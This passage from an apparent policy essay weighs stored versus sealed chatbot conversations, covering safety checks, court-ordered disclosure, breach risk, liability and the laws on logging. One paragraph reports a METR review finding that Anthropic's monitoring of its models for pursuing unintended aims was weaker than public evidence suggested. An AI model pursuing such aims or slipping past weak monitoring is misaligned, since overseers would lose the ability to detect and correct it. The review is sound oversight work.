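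The episode also shows why stored text is valuable. The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 5 model check every message people sent during the eleven months. Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic could still have discovered that the filter had been off if the conversations had run in a stateless enclave, but it couldn't have found out what people did while it was off.

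Outside evaluators have also questioned how well Anthropic monitors its models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR (2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they believed its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

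Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. The monitoring described in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) mostly concerns the company's own use of its models, so the finding is limited evidence of how well Anthropic monitors customers' chats. It is still relevant because a company has more access to its staff's work with a model than to customers' conversations. If monitoring can be weak even with that access, being able to read customers' chats does not guarantee safety.

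### What stored conversations expose

In December 2025, a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to opposing lawyers in a copyright case brought by the New York Times. Within three months the demand had grown to more than 100 million, as Christakis (2026) explains in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* Almost all of the users had nothing to do with the case. The conversations were de-identified, which reduces the danger, but people often reveal who they are in what they type.

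Courts can also order a company to preserve conversations it would otherwise delete. Christakis warns that such orders can override both user deletions and temporary chats, so users who were promised deletion after 30 days can't count on it. He also discusses "reverse-prompt" warrants, in which police would ask a provider to name everyone who typed a certain prompt. That power could be frightening if the prompt were "how to get abortion pills".

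Ordinary lawsuits can also expose conversations. TechSpot describes a teenager's lawsuit against several social media companies in which his ChatGPT messages came up, including one about what his father had said he might receive in a settlement. His lawyer said the messages did not affect the outcome, but that a fifteen-year-old may tell a chatbot things he wouldn't tell a therapist, without realising that they could appear in an expert's report for the other side.

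Breaches are another risk, and Christakis lists earlier incidents involving open databases, leaky sharing features and exposed credentials. The longer a provider keeps conversations, the more a thief can take. The service with 10 million conversations a day would hold 300 million under a 30-day rule and 3.65 billion if it kept everything for a year. Most of the safety practices described earlier would still work with 30-day retention, so indefinite retention is hard to justify on safety grounds.

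People who know that somebody may read their words can also stop asking. The digital-rights group EFF predicts this effect for questions about abortion, protests and abusive relationships, and Barczentewicz predicts it for worrying symptoms. Neither prediction is a measurement, but if they are right, readable logs have a safety cost of their own. A chatbot can't offer a helpline to someone who never mentions suicide:

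people helped = people at risk × share who mention it × share who get a good answer

Suppose that half of 1,000 people at risk would mention it to a readable chatbot, which answers 95% of them well and so helps 475. If 60% would mention it to a sealed chatbot, that chatbot would help more people if it answered at least 80% of them well. If only 52% would mention it, the sealed chatbot would have to answer 92% well. Sealing could therefore help more people even with a poorly calibrated filter, but only if privacy substantially changes what they say. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning volunteers to different privacy settings and asking them afterwards what they had held back.

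### No knowledge, no liability?

Sealing a chatbot may also protect its provider in court. Many lawsuits against chatbot companies depend on what the company knew or should have known. Christakis and Swire point out that the more carefully a provider monitors for danger, the easier it is to prove later that it had a warning. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the province could not accuse OpenAI of ignoring the flag on the account if OpenAI had never flagged it. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports 30 further suits by witnesses to the shooting.

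If a provider can't read a conversation, no one can show that the provider knew what it contained. Christakis and Swire call this "no knowledge, no liability", though they accept that plaintiffs could still argue that the provider should have known enough to reduce the harm. They conclude that accountability has to move to the design phase, when the provider trains the model to refuse certain requests and decides what its classifiers should detect.

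According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, people suing over companion chatbots typically allege defective design, failure to warn users, and negligence in not adding reasonable safeguards. None of these claims necessarily requires proof that an employee saw the harmful conversation. A family might argue, for example, that Meta released a chatbot knowing its safeguards would weaken in long conversations. Sealing conversations therefore removes claims that depend on such proof, but a provider may still be liable without it.

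It also makes the remaining claims harder to prove. If a user dies after an Incognito Chat and the app has erased the session, the family may have no record of what the chatbot wrote. They could look for other evidence of a bad design, such as the provider's test results, the complaints it received, and how long it took to respond. Meta's public log could show which software versions the company had registered by that date. If Meta had kept a copy of the filter and a court ordered the company to produce it, investigators could then test it with similar conversations.

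Liability can discourage monitoring, because a provider that monitors badly can be sued for what it missed and would face less legal risk if it made conversations unreadable to itself. Courts could correct this by expecting more testing before release from providers that choose not to see how their chatbots are used.

### Which laws require logs?

The three main sets of rules relevant to monitoring conversations require much less than a readable archive of everybody's chats, although a provider might cite a legal duty to monitor as its reason for keeping them.

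| Law | What the provider must do | What information that takes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Monitor performance after release and keep event logs for at least six months if it controls them | Performance data and records of events, not necessarily full conversations | The 2024 Act set August 2026 as the main start date; the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest |
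| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Track and report serious incidents | Evidence that an incident happened, from any source | Applies since August 2025; the Commission gained enforcement powers in August 2026 |
| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | Follow a protocol for suicidal users and report yearly how often it referred people to crisis services | A count, with no personal information | In force since January 2026; yearly reports start in July 2027 |
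| US law on child sexual abuse material | Report apparent material once it knows of it | The reported material, which it must then preserve for a year | In force |

The EU's monitoring rules for high-risk systems would apply to a chatbot that a company offered for sorting job applications, for example, but they don't cover a general chatbot merely because it is popular. If a chatbot covered by these rules ran in an enclave that kept nothing, it would have trouble meeting the logging rule. The duty to report serious incidents applies to the developers of the most powerful general models, whatever people use them for. A provider can learn of a death from a newspaper, a lawsuit or a user's family, but without logs it would probably hear of fewer incidents and find it harder to establish whether the model contributed.

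If Incognito Chat counts as a companion chatbot under California's law, which is open to argument, Meta would have to report how often it had referred users to crisis services. Meta's published list of exports includes no referral count, but adding one would be a small design change, since the enclave could add up the referrals and release a total with noise added. The law also requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts. To show that a detector meets that standard, a provider would need some readable conversations, though volunteers could supply them.

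US law requires providers to report child abuse material they know about, whether or not they search for it. If a user reports an Incognito Chat that contains such material, Meta therefore has to pass it on. The duty is less clear if Meta's own classifier in the enclave detects abuse but no one at Meta learns of it, though Meta probably lacks the knowledge that the statute requires.
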